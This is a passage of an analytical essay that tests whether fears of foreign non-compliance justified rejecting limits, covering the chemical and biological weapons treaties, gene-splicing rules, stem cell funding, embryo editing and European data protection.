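Force or the threat of it was a major reason other countries disarmed. UN inspectors destroyed most of Iraq's arsenal after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and Iraq joined the ban only after the American invasion of 2003 had removed Saddam Hussein. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States, when sanctions were hurting Libya and Iraq had just been invaded on suspicion of hiding such weapons. He still kept some mustard shells, which Libya's new government declared after his fall in 2011.

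North Korea behaved as Helms and Kyl expected. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated the North's chemical weapons stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes. In 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The United States and South Korea blamed North Korea, which denied it.

Kyl's longer list has proved less accurate. South Korea had signed in 1993, and it ratified five days after Kyl's speech. Taiwan can't join, because the UN doesn't recognise it as a state. Of the seven others, Sudan, Serbia and Libya had joined by 2007, Iraq and Syria joined later, and only Egypt and North Korea are still outside. Joining doesn't guarantee compliance, and Sudan now faces allegations that it used chemical weapons in its civil war. The OPCW's director-general told member governments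 that the organisation has no authority to investigate there on its own initiative (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Russia and the United States owned about 94% of that. Both missed the treaty's original 2007 deadline for destroying everything, and then an extension to 2012. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, when workers at an army depot in Kentucky destroyed its final sarin rocket. That completed the destruction of every declared stockpile in the world.

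### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the treaty the next month under pressure from Washington and Moscow, to avoid American airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria handed over its declared chemicals in 2014, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it had declared.

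The Syrian air force kept using gas. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The government also dropped chlorine on several towns. In 2016 a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of it on Kafr Zeita and injured 35 people. The OPCW did not attribute that attack to the Syrian air force until January 2026. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical that no country has to give up, so inspecting stockpiles would not have prevented the chlorine attacks.

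Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that they had identified since 2014, of which Syria had settled only seven. Most of the others involved possible undeclared agents and munitions in large quantities. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything, and Syria did nothing. The members then suspended its voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any country, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*. The suspension was unlikely to matter much to a government fighting for its survival.

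Proof came after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now suspects that more than 100 others were involved in the programme. In May 2026 its teams found a hidden cache of more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* Sampson's *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that the bombs were of the type used at Khan Shaykhun. A United Nations official told the Security Council that the rockets matched those from Ghouta.

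The members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). Inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026). The search is still difficult, even with a government that wants to help. When a team arrived at a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, Syrian officials said somebody had already taken them to a scrapyard. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Arms Control Today that a fully accurate declaration will probably never be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

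Syria joined and cheated, as the treaty's opponents had said such states would. Inspectors could tell that its declaration was false but couldn't find the weapons it left out while Assad controlled access to them. Cohen's hope that the treaty would do better against large programmes was only partly borne out. Inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes, but nobody yet knows how much Assad kept.

### Russia and the new nerve agents

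The agents that Helms accused Russia of developing are now known as Novichoks. In March 2018 one of them poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. In 2020 a German military laboratory found another Novichok in samples from Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. OPCW tests supported the British and German findings about the chemicals, but didn't establish who had used them. Russia denies carrying out either attack.

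Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that another poison, epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog, had killed him. The treaty's lists don't include epibatidine, and they didn't include Novichoks until 2020. Such omissions make routine inspections less useful, but the treaty still bans the use of any toxic chemical to kill or harm people, whether or not it is listed.

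OPCW experts have confirmed the presence of CS on the battlefield in Ukraine. CS is a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a weapon. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW has a mandate to identify attackers in Syria, but its members would have to agree to give it one for Ukraine.

Helms was right about the new agents, and the poisonings suggest that Russia kept a secret capability after declaring that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. But an assassin needs only a tiny amount. Russia destroyed roughly 40,000 tonnes under inspection, which could have supplied an army, the threat American soldiers had prepared for throughout the Cold War.

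### What the United States gained and gave up

The treaty was about to take effect whether or not the Senate approved it, and the United States was going to destroy its stockpile either way. Staying out would therefore have preserved the legal right to retaliate with gas, which the generals didn't want, and spared American companies the inspections. One opponent said the treaty would directly cost industry more than $200 million a year. Biden answered that if the United States stayed out, the treaty's trade limits would cost American exporters at least hundreds of millions a year. Both figures came from partisans, but judging by them, money was probably not a strong reason to refuse.

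An American refusal probably would not have restrained anyone. North Korea would have ignored it. Assad would have had the same reasons to use gas, and the United States would have been in a weak position to insist that Syria join a treaty the Senate had rejected. Russia might have taken longer to ratify, or not ratified at all.

The opponents' best argument was that the treaty would create a false sense of security, and events gave it some support. John Kerry, who had spoken for the treaty as a senator, wrongly said as secretary of state in 2014 that the deal with Syria had removed all of its chemical weapons. But the United States didn't treat the treaty as a substitute for force, and fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. There is also no known case of a state building chemical weapons with help it obtained under the two articles that Helms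 and Moore feared.

### Verdict on the prediction and the inference

Ten years after the treaty took effect, the prediction was right. Of the four states that Helms named as outsiders, only Libya had joined, and it was hiding chemical shells. Today the prediction is partly right. North Korea is still outside and Russia has very probably broken the treaty, but Libya and Iraq have given up their weapons and Syria's new government is helping inspectors find what Assad hid. War and the fall of dictators contributed at least as much to this change as the treaty did.

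The inference was wrong. Membership required the United States to give up little that it wanted to keep, and there is no good reason to think its enemies would have had less gas if the Senate had voted no.

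## Biological weapons: the United States stopped and the Soviet Union did not

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty existed, and asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972, just as it was starting the largest biological weapons programme in history. This was a far larger violation than Syria's hiding of part of its chemical arsenal, so the case is a strong test of whether a rival's cheating can make restraint a mistake.

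### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. Its stockpile included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, along with supplies of wheat rust, a crop disease, which the army had to keep replacing because they decayed. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme. The Vietnam War was already adding to that criticism.

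The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the arguments in October. Germs are hard to control and slow to work. To retaliate with germs, the Americans would have to notice an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, both sides would be using nuclear weapons anyway. The staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought incapacitating germs might help only in a first strike on a poorly defended country that could not escalate.

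The United States could also rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

Germ weapons were also cheap, and almost any industrial country could make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent papers on their high risk and limited value to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. Meselson argued that a country with a huge nuclear arsenal had no reason to help perfect a cheap substitute that others could copy.

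None of these reasons depended on what the Soviet Union did next. That mattered because American intelligence on other countries' germ weapons was very limited, as the staff admitted.

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons and limited the programme to defensive research. It still allowed scientists to study offensive uses where defence required it, and it required the CIA to keep monitoring other countries. In February 1970 Nixon also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army then destroyed its stocks.

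The United States gave up weapons that worked. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "reached fruition" after 25 years of work. The National Security Council's staff accepted that a small amount of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but objected that the United States had no good occasion to use them.

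### A treaty without inspections

Britain had proposed a treaty against germ weapons in the summer of 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It was the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). Members may not develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons, but they may work with them for medical, protective and other peaceful purposes.

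The treaty has no inspectors, unlike the later ban on chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Few people in Washington seem to have minded. In a November 1974 letter, a staff member of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (1974) called the coming session on the two treaties the "Geneva Protocol hearing", after the older ban on using gas and germs in war. When Fred Iklé, the director of the government's arms control agency, testified that December, he spent much of his time on whether the Protocol covered tear gas and weedkillers, which American forces had used in Vietnam.

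In *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, Iklé told the senators that checking compliance in "relatively closed societies" was difficult, especially for the ban on developing weapons. But he said the weapons were of dubious military use, so the United States was not giving up a worthwhile option and "verifiability is therefore less important". He also argued that the treaty would discourage secret competition in biology, and that refusing to ratify it would free other countries to make weapons the United States had already given up. He warned the senators not to treat the lack of verification as a precedent for other arms agreements.

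The official was warning that Moscow could cheat, not predicting that it would, and still wanted the treaty. In 1969, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had held out against a purely defensive programme. But even the council meeting that settled the matter had focused on chemical weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously. There is little trace of anyone prominent predicting that the Soviet Union would sign and then expand its programme.

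### The secret programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was producing so little that the military command considered closing it, according to one of its scientists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes what happened next. The official papers are still secret, so the account relies heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme but never attended the top-level meetings.

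Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to rebuild their biological weapons programme around genetic engineering. A new section of the defence ministry, the 15th Directorate, took charge. Much of the research went to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as part of the civilian drug and microbiology industry. Biopreparat and the military institutes worked on weapons against people under the codename Ferment, while institutes under the agriculture ministry worked on weapons against crops and livestock under the codename Ekology. Estimates of the programme's total staff at its peak reach about 60,000.

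Soviet scientists turned anthrax, plague, smallpox and Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, into weapons. They also altered germs to make them deadlier, hardier or resistant to common antibiotics. Several of the scientists Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed believed that the military meant to use the weapons on Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or on China, which had far more people than the Soviet Union.

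In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had at first found that explanation plausible, led a team to the city after the Soviet collapse and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died along the same line further out, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain.

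The outbreak made American officials suspicious well before they had proof. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the Soviet Union had produced germ weapons and the equipment to deliver them. But the West learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), written with Stephen Handelman.

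In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. He ordered an end to the programme, and Russia promised to let British and American experts into its biological sites. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, hoped in its 1993 report *Arms Control* that these visits might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. The Russian defence ministry never opened its own institutes. After Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin, Russia went back to saying that all the work had been defensive.

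### Why Moscow did not follow

The United States dismantled its biological weapons programme openly. American and foreign journalists watched the army destroy its germ stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured laboratories that the Americans were handing over to cancer researchers, though he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, still told weapons scientists that the Pentagon was continuing the programme in universities and private companies, and that they had to match it.

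Some of the disbelief was probably sincere. Soviet officers tended to assume anything in an American military journal had official approval, and in 1970 one such journal ran an article on germs that would attack only certain races. The defensive research that Nixon had kept also looked suspicious, since it could include studying offensive uses. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had ignored Nixon's order and kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations helped motivate the Soviet programme. They may have helped sustain it, but they came too late to explain a decision made by 1971.

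American intelligence also deliberately encouraged Soviet suspicion that the United States had a secret germ programme. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the Americans, and others passed Moscow false reports of one. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time they were receiving the reports. The expansion had already begun, so the deception can't have started it, but it was at odds with the American aim of getting the Soviet Union to stop.

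Soviet intelligence chiefs probably knew the truth, since they saw the raw reports. Zilinskas puts more weight on ambition inside the Soviet system. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, which Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed in favour of Trofim Lysenko's quack theories. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody in the party leadership would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". His military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, had run the old programme and wanted to save it, and the claim of an American threat helped both men whether or not it was true.

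### Would the United States have been better off continuing?

Nixon's decision left the Soviet Union with a type of weapon that its main enemy, the United States, had given up and didn't know it faced. The United States ended routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, because the disease had disappeared there, while Soviet laboratories were working on smallpox as a weapon. NATO countries were poorly prepared for an attack on their people, livestock or crops. According to Zilinskas, governments widely understood how weak the treaty was only after the revelations of 1989 and 1992. War was avoided partly by luck, and a policy that leaves a country exposed to engineered plague can be bad even if nobody ever releases the plague.

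The United States was short of vaccines, detectors and knowledge of what the Soviet Union was doing. More anthrax bombs would not have supplied these, and Nixon's order permitted all the missing defensive work. An offensive programme might have kept more American experts alert to what was possible, which is a real argument against stopping. But it would have been an expensive way to stay informed, and the order already let scientists study offensive uses for defensive reasons.

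It is also unclear whether an American germ arsenal would have deterred anyone. The United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons, which could answer a germ attack faster and more reliably. Many of the people running the Soviet programme believed that the American one still existed, and advocates of the Soviet programme used that belief to argue for more money. A real American programme would presumably have strengthened their case.

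Continuing would also have kept the United States out of the treaty, and the Soviet programme would then have been a legal response to an American one. Because both countries had joined, Yeltsin had to admit a violation, and Britain and the United States had grounds to demand access, though they got only some of what they demanded.

The hope of discouraging other countries was only partly fulfilled. By the end of the 1980s at least half a dozen had decided to develop germ weapons, and by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. More countries might have sought germ weapons if the United States had kept treating them as a normal part of a modern arsenal, but there is no way to know how many.

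Giving up germ weapons looks like the better choice for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, because the United States had no good use for them. The Soviet Union spent heavily on germ weapons it never used in a war, and the clearest victims of its programme were its own citizens in Sverdlovsk.

### Who is suspected now

The US State Department concluded in its 2024 report on arms control compliance that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, in breach of the treaty. It also raised concerns about work in China and Iran. These are one government's findings, and it has published little of the evidence. Zilinskas notes that Russia's military institutes remain closed to outsiders and probably still hold the Soviet germ strains, and that in 2012 Putin listed "genetic" weapons among the weapons of the future.

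Russia denies breaking the treaty and accuses the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it took that accusation to the Security Council, in the first formal complaint under the treaty. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

Members negotiated for years over an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared that they would expose defensive research and business secrets. Opponents of the chemical weapons treaty had made similar arguments four years earlier. In 2022 the members set up a working group that could again consider verification and legally binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress was unlikely given the state of international relations.

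### The two verdicts

A prediction that rivals wouldn't comply would have been right after ten years, because the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty on an enormous scale. Whether it would be right today is unsettled, because the American finding against Russia rests mostly on secret evidence. But hardly anyone seems to have made this prediction before the Senate voted, so the case does not count as a success for people who said that rivals wouldn't comply.

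It was wrong to infer that the United States should keep its germ weapons because the Soviet Union would cheat. The Soviet Union did cheat, about as badly as a rival can, and the United States still had no good reason to want the weapons back.

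## Gene splicing, stem cells and edited embryos: did the research move abroad?

Most biologists publish their results, unlike Soviet weapons scientists, who worked in secret, so it is easier to check whether a limit on research in one country pushed the work into others. Opponents of the 2001 American limits on funding for embryonic stem cell research worried that the work would move abroad, and people now raise the same worry about bans on gene-edited babies. When scientists imposed an earlier pause on their own gene-splicing research in 1974, the possible defectors were mostly other university laboratories.

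### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but dropped the idea after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

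In April 1974 Berg met a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. They agreed to ask researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The group's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in the journals Science and Nature that July.

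The letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nevertheless describes the pause as "universally observed". This description can only apply to laboratories that other scientists could see, since nobody was checking the Soviet military's. But the pause was easy to keep because it lasted about seven months, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and a biologist who broke it would have had to publish the evidence to get any credit. Britain's Medical Research Council also told its scientists to comply.

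About 150 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. Their statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), called the hazards extremely difficult to assess. The scientists agreed that a few experiments should stay off limits but most could resume behind barriers that matched the suspected risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them.

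The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They applied only to scientists who took NIH money, so private companies could legally ignore them. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the European Molecular Biology Organization as a key actor in issuing guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain set up its own committee to review experiments, with seats for trade unions that represented laboratory workers.

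The best-known breach of the American guidelines happened in San Francisco, where a team copied the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They repeated the work with a certified carrier and announced the result without mentioning the first attempt.

Some work did go abroad, though to meet American rules rather than to escape them. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the American guidelines required a maximum-security laboratory and the team couldn't get one at home. Contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech, a Californian start-up, had already made human insulin in bacteria using genes that its partners built chemically, so the strict rules on natural human DNA didn't apply.

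### Why governments relaxed the gene-splicing rules

Researchers soon had better evidence about the risks. Tests suggested that the weakened bacteria could not easily cause an epidemic, and that DNA from a tumour virus was much less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. No laboratory doing the work caused an outbreak. NIH loosened its guidelines in 1979, then much faster in the early 1980s, and other industrial countries loosened theirs at about the same time.

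After 1978, worry about international commercial competition added to the pressure on Britain to relax its rules (Wright, 2016, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*). The claim that rivals wouldn't comply therefore came up mainly as a reason to loosen controls that already looked too strict. Since the main countries loosened them together, nobody found out how much research would have left a country that kept them.

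The pause and the guidelines probably set the research back by two or three years at most. In hindsight, much of that delay added little safety because the hazard turned out to be small, not because of anything foreign laboratories did. Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, remembered it fondly, and in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) they called it the start of "an exceptional era for science". American companies went on to dominate the new biotechnology industry.

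### The 2001 limits on stem cell money

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. In 1998, James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate them from human embryos. Obtaining the cells destroyed the embryo. Congress had already barred federal money for research that destroyed embryos, and Thomson relied on a company, Geron, for support.

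On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (self-renewing stocks of cells), but not for making new ones or studying any made later. The policy did not limit private or state money. It released the first federal grants for the field, but scientists had expected more from the Clinton administration's plans, and most of the approved lines turned out to be contaminated by mouse cells.

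Newspapers and scientific journals carried warnings in 2001 and 2002 that the United States would lose its competitive position. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden had permissive rules and did not intend to copy Bush's. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego complained of having to raise private money and set up a separate laboratory, and said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

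Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to measure the policy's effect on American stem cell research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, all published before the policy, and counted the papers that cited them each year. A laboratory building on that work would almost have to cite at least one. They then did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998 and that the policy didn't restrict. If American scientists kept up in RNA interference but fell behind in stem cells, the policy was the likely reason.

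Relative to the rest of the world and to that benchmark, American follow-on research was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–2003 and 29% lower in 2004–2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 2001 drop is somewhat hard to attribute to the policy, because Bush announced it in August and papers take months to produce. Furman and colleagues attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, which is plausible but means the policy itself can't explain the whole drop.

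The recovery was faster at the 25 leading American universities, which had nearly caught up by 2004, than at others, which were still behind in 2007. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State governments helped only after the rebound had begun, starting with New Jersey's research grants in December 2005.

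In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted papers instead of citations and followed the field until 2010. They credited a paper to every country where one of its authors worked.

| Share of papers, 1999–2010 | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference (from 1998) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
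| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

On these figures, the United States lost nothing overall. That is consistent with the earlier slump, because even a severe early loss would barely show in the total. Of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published by 2010, only 42 appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery.

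The countries that did fall behind were those with tighter laws on the research itself. Germany produced 8% of papers on other stem cells but 4% of those on embryonic stem cells, and Japan produced 9% and 4%. Work does seem to have shifted towards permissive countries, but mostly from countries other than the one whose policy caused the alarm.

Inside the United States, the research moved from federal grants to other funding. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, when federal support was under $100 million a year, although Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the money states had approved had been awarded as research grants by then. California alone accounted for 30% of American papers. The policy clearly affected only the making of new cell lines, which was its target but made up less than a tenth of the field.

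Researchers in China, India and Brazil also told an interviewer that American reluctance had made the field more attractive to them. This is close to leakage in the strict sense, and it should disappoint anyone who supported the policy in order to save embryos. But many supporters had the narrower aim of keeping taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos, and research in Singapore could not defeat that aim.

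President Barack Obama lifted the limits in March 2009. By then scientists in Japan and Wisconsin had shown how to make similar cells from ordinary adult ones, without embryos. A Japanese laboratory did this first, even though Japan's restrictive rules had reduced the country's share of embryonic stem cell papers.

### He Jiankui and the Chinese response

CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place so that scientists can change it. Doctors already use it on patients' blood and liver cells, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. A change to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, and so can be passed to later generations. CRISPR also tends to edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Clinics can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they can't be sure what the rest contain.

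In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. He calls them three "healthy, beautiful babies", but no independent scientist has evaluated them (The New York Times, 2026).

Chinese guidelines had forbidden the reproductive use of edited embryos since 2003, so He Jiankui's experiment broke a limit that China shared with other countries. In December 2019 a court found that his team had forged ethics documents, convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Investigators concluded that he had worked around official supervision. That conclusion suited officials, but the government's later actions are consistent with it.

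Chinese prosecutors had to rely on the law against unlicensed medicine because the 2003 guidelines carried no criminal penalty. Since March 2021, China's criminal code has made it an offence to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Russia's government also held back one of its own scientists, Denis Rebrikov, who said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos. The health ministry called the idea premature.

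A state that rejects a limit can pay thousands of people to work for decades, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons, and can shield them from punishment, while a lone researcher has a small team and a career to lose. He Jiankui's experiment gave China no lead in medicine that other countries needed to match, and the sensible response was better policing. But the world learned of the births only because a journalist found the trial's registration and He wanted the credit, so somebody who edited embryos quietly might never be caught.

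### The companies that want to edit embryos

The next people to challenge the limits were American entrepreneurs. Since late 2015 Congress has attached a rider to the federal budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials in which an edited embryo would start a pregnancy. In practice this makes such a pregnancy illegal in the United States, as it is in many other countries. The main companies reported to be pursuing embryo editing in 2025–26 were these:

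| Company | Base | Where it planned or considered working | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Genomics | New York | United States | Closed by March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | New York | United States only | Testing its method in September 2026 |
| Bootstrap Bio | California | Honduras, for trials on adults | Stopped work in late 2025 |
| Preventive | San Francisco | Possibly the United Arab Emirates | Research stage in April 2026 |

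Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, co-founded Manhattan Genomics, originally called Manhattan Project. NPR (2025) reported that it was the first company to announce that it would try to make gene-edited babies. After Manhattan Genomics closed, Tie started Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin was still testing its technology.

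A company can stay in the country and still try to get around the ban. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account, reports that Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which let some seriously ill patients take treatments that federal regulators haven't approved. It is very uncertain whether a court would extend these laws to an embryo.

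Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that Bootstrap Bio was seeking investors for work on disease and on enhancing desirable traits. Its co-founder suggested running trials on adults, not embryos, in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) also quotes Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, who told a meeting in California that with enough money one could "probably get this done" abroad within 12 to 24 months. Leaders of three professional societies for gene and cell therapy thought the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

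So these companies are looking for looser rules, but none has announced a pregnancy. Moving abroad doesn't remove every obstacle, because the Broad Institute, which licenses two of the more precise editing methods, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

The limits also do patients very little harm at present. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help mainly where every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that found fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The number is higher elsewhere. Perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa are certain to pass on sickle cell mutations, but a hurried American experiment would not help them.

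### Did the rivals go ahead, and did it matter?

| Limit | Prediction | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause on gene splicing, 1974–75 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stem cell funding limits, 2001–09 | Right | Partly right |
| Bans on pregnancies with edited embryos | Wrong so far | Wrong so far |

The mark for gene splicing is weak evidence of how well opponents forecast events, because they mostly objected to the loss of scientific freedom and few seem to have predicted that other countries wouldn't comply. By 1985 the pause was long over and the main countries had together relaxed the controls that followed it, so the mark at ten years is the same as the mark today.

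Opponents of the stem cell limits were right that permissive countries would carry on, and ten years later those countries still had not adopted Bush's policy. There is no separate mark for today because the United States has since dropped the policy. The inference gets "partly right" because American scientists fell behind for a few years, and those without rich universities or foreign partners for longer, but the lasting loss of position that opponents feared didn't happen.

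The American budget rider on edited embryos is just over ten years old, so one mark covers both dates. People often make the claim without naming a rival, as in the title of an article reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, *Why gene-editing babies is moral and certain to happen*. That version had already come true in 2018, when He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The testable version is about governments, and the Chinese government made its law stricter. The inference could look better if editing ever reliably produced healthier or cleverer children, since parents and perhaps governments would then worry about being left behind. But intelligence depends on so many genes that experts doubt editing could raise it much.

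## European data protection: foreign adoption, foreign evasion and the cost to European firms

A country that limits its own scientists has little control over laboratories abroad. The European Union wrote its privacy law to bind foreign companies too, so this case tests whether a rule can constrain foreign rivals who are expected to ignore it.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, replacing a 1995 directive. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use personal data. People can demand to see the data a company holds about them or to have it deleted.

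### How the rules reach foreign companies

The 1995 Directive applied to companies that had a branch in the EU or used equipment there. The GDPR also applies to any company in the world that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. This makes it a market-access condition, a rule that foreign companies must meet to do business with the people it protects. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

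Both laws also restrict transfers of data out of the EU. Otherwise a company could escape them by moving its files to a country with no privacy law, a form of leakage. The European Commission can approve countries whose protection it considers adequate, and by May 2025 it had approved 15 countries and territories (Irish Data Protection Commission, 2025). To send data anywhere else, a company usually has to sign a standard contract with the recipient and check that local law won't make the contract ineffective. The ozone treaty's ban on CFC imports from non-members gave outsiders a similar reason to comply.

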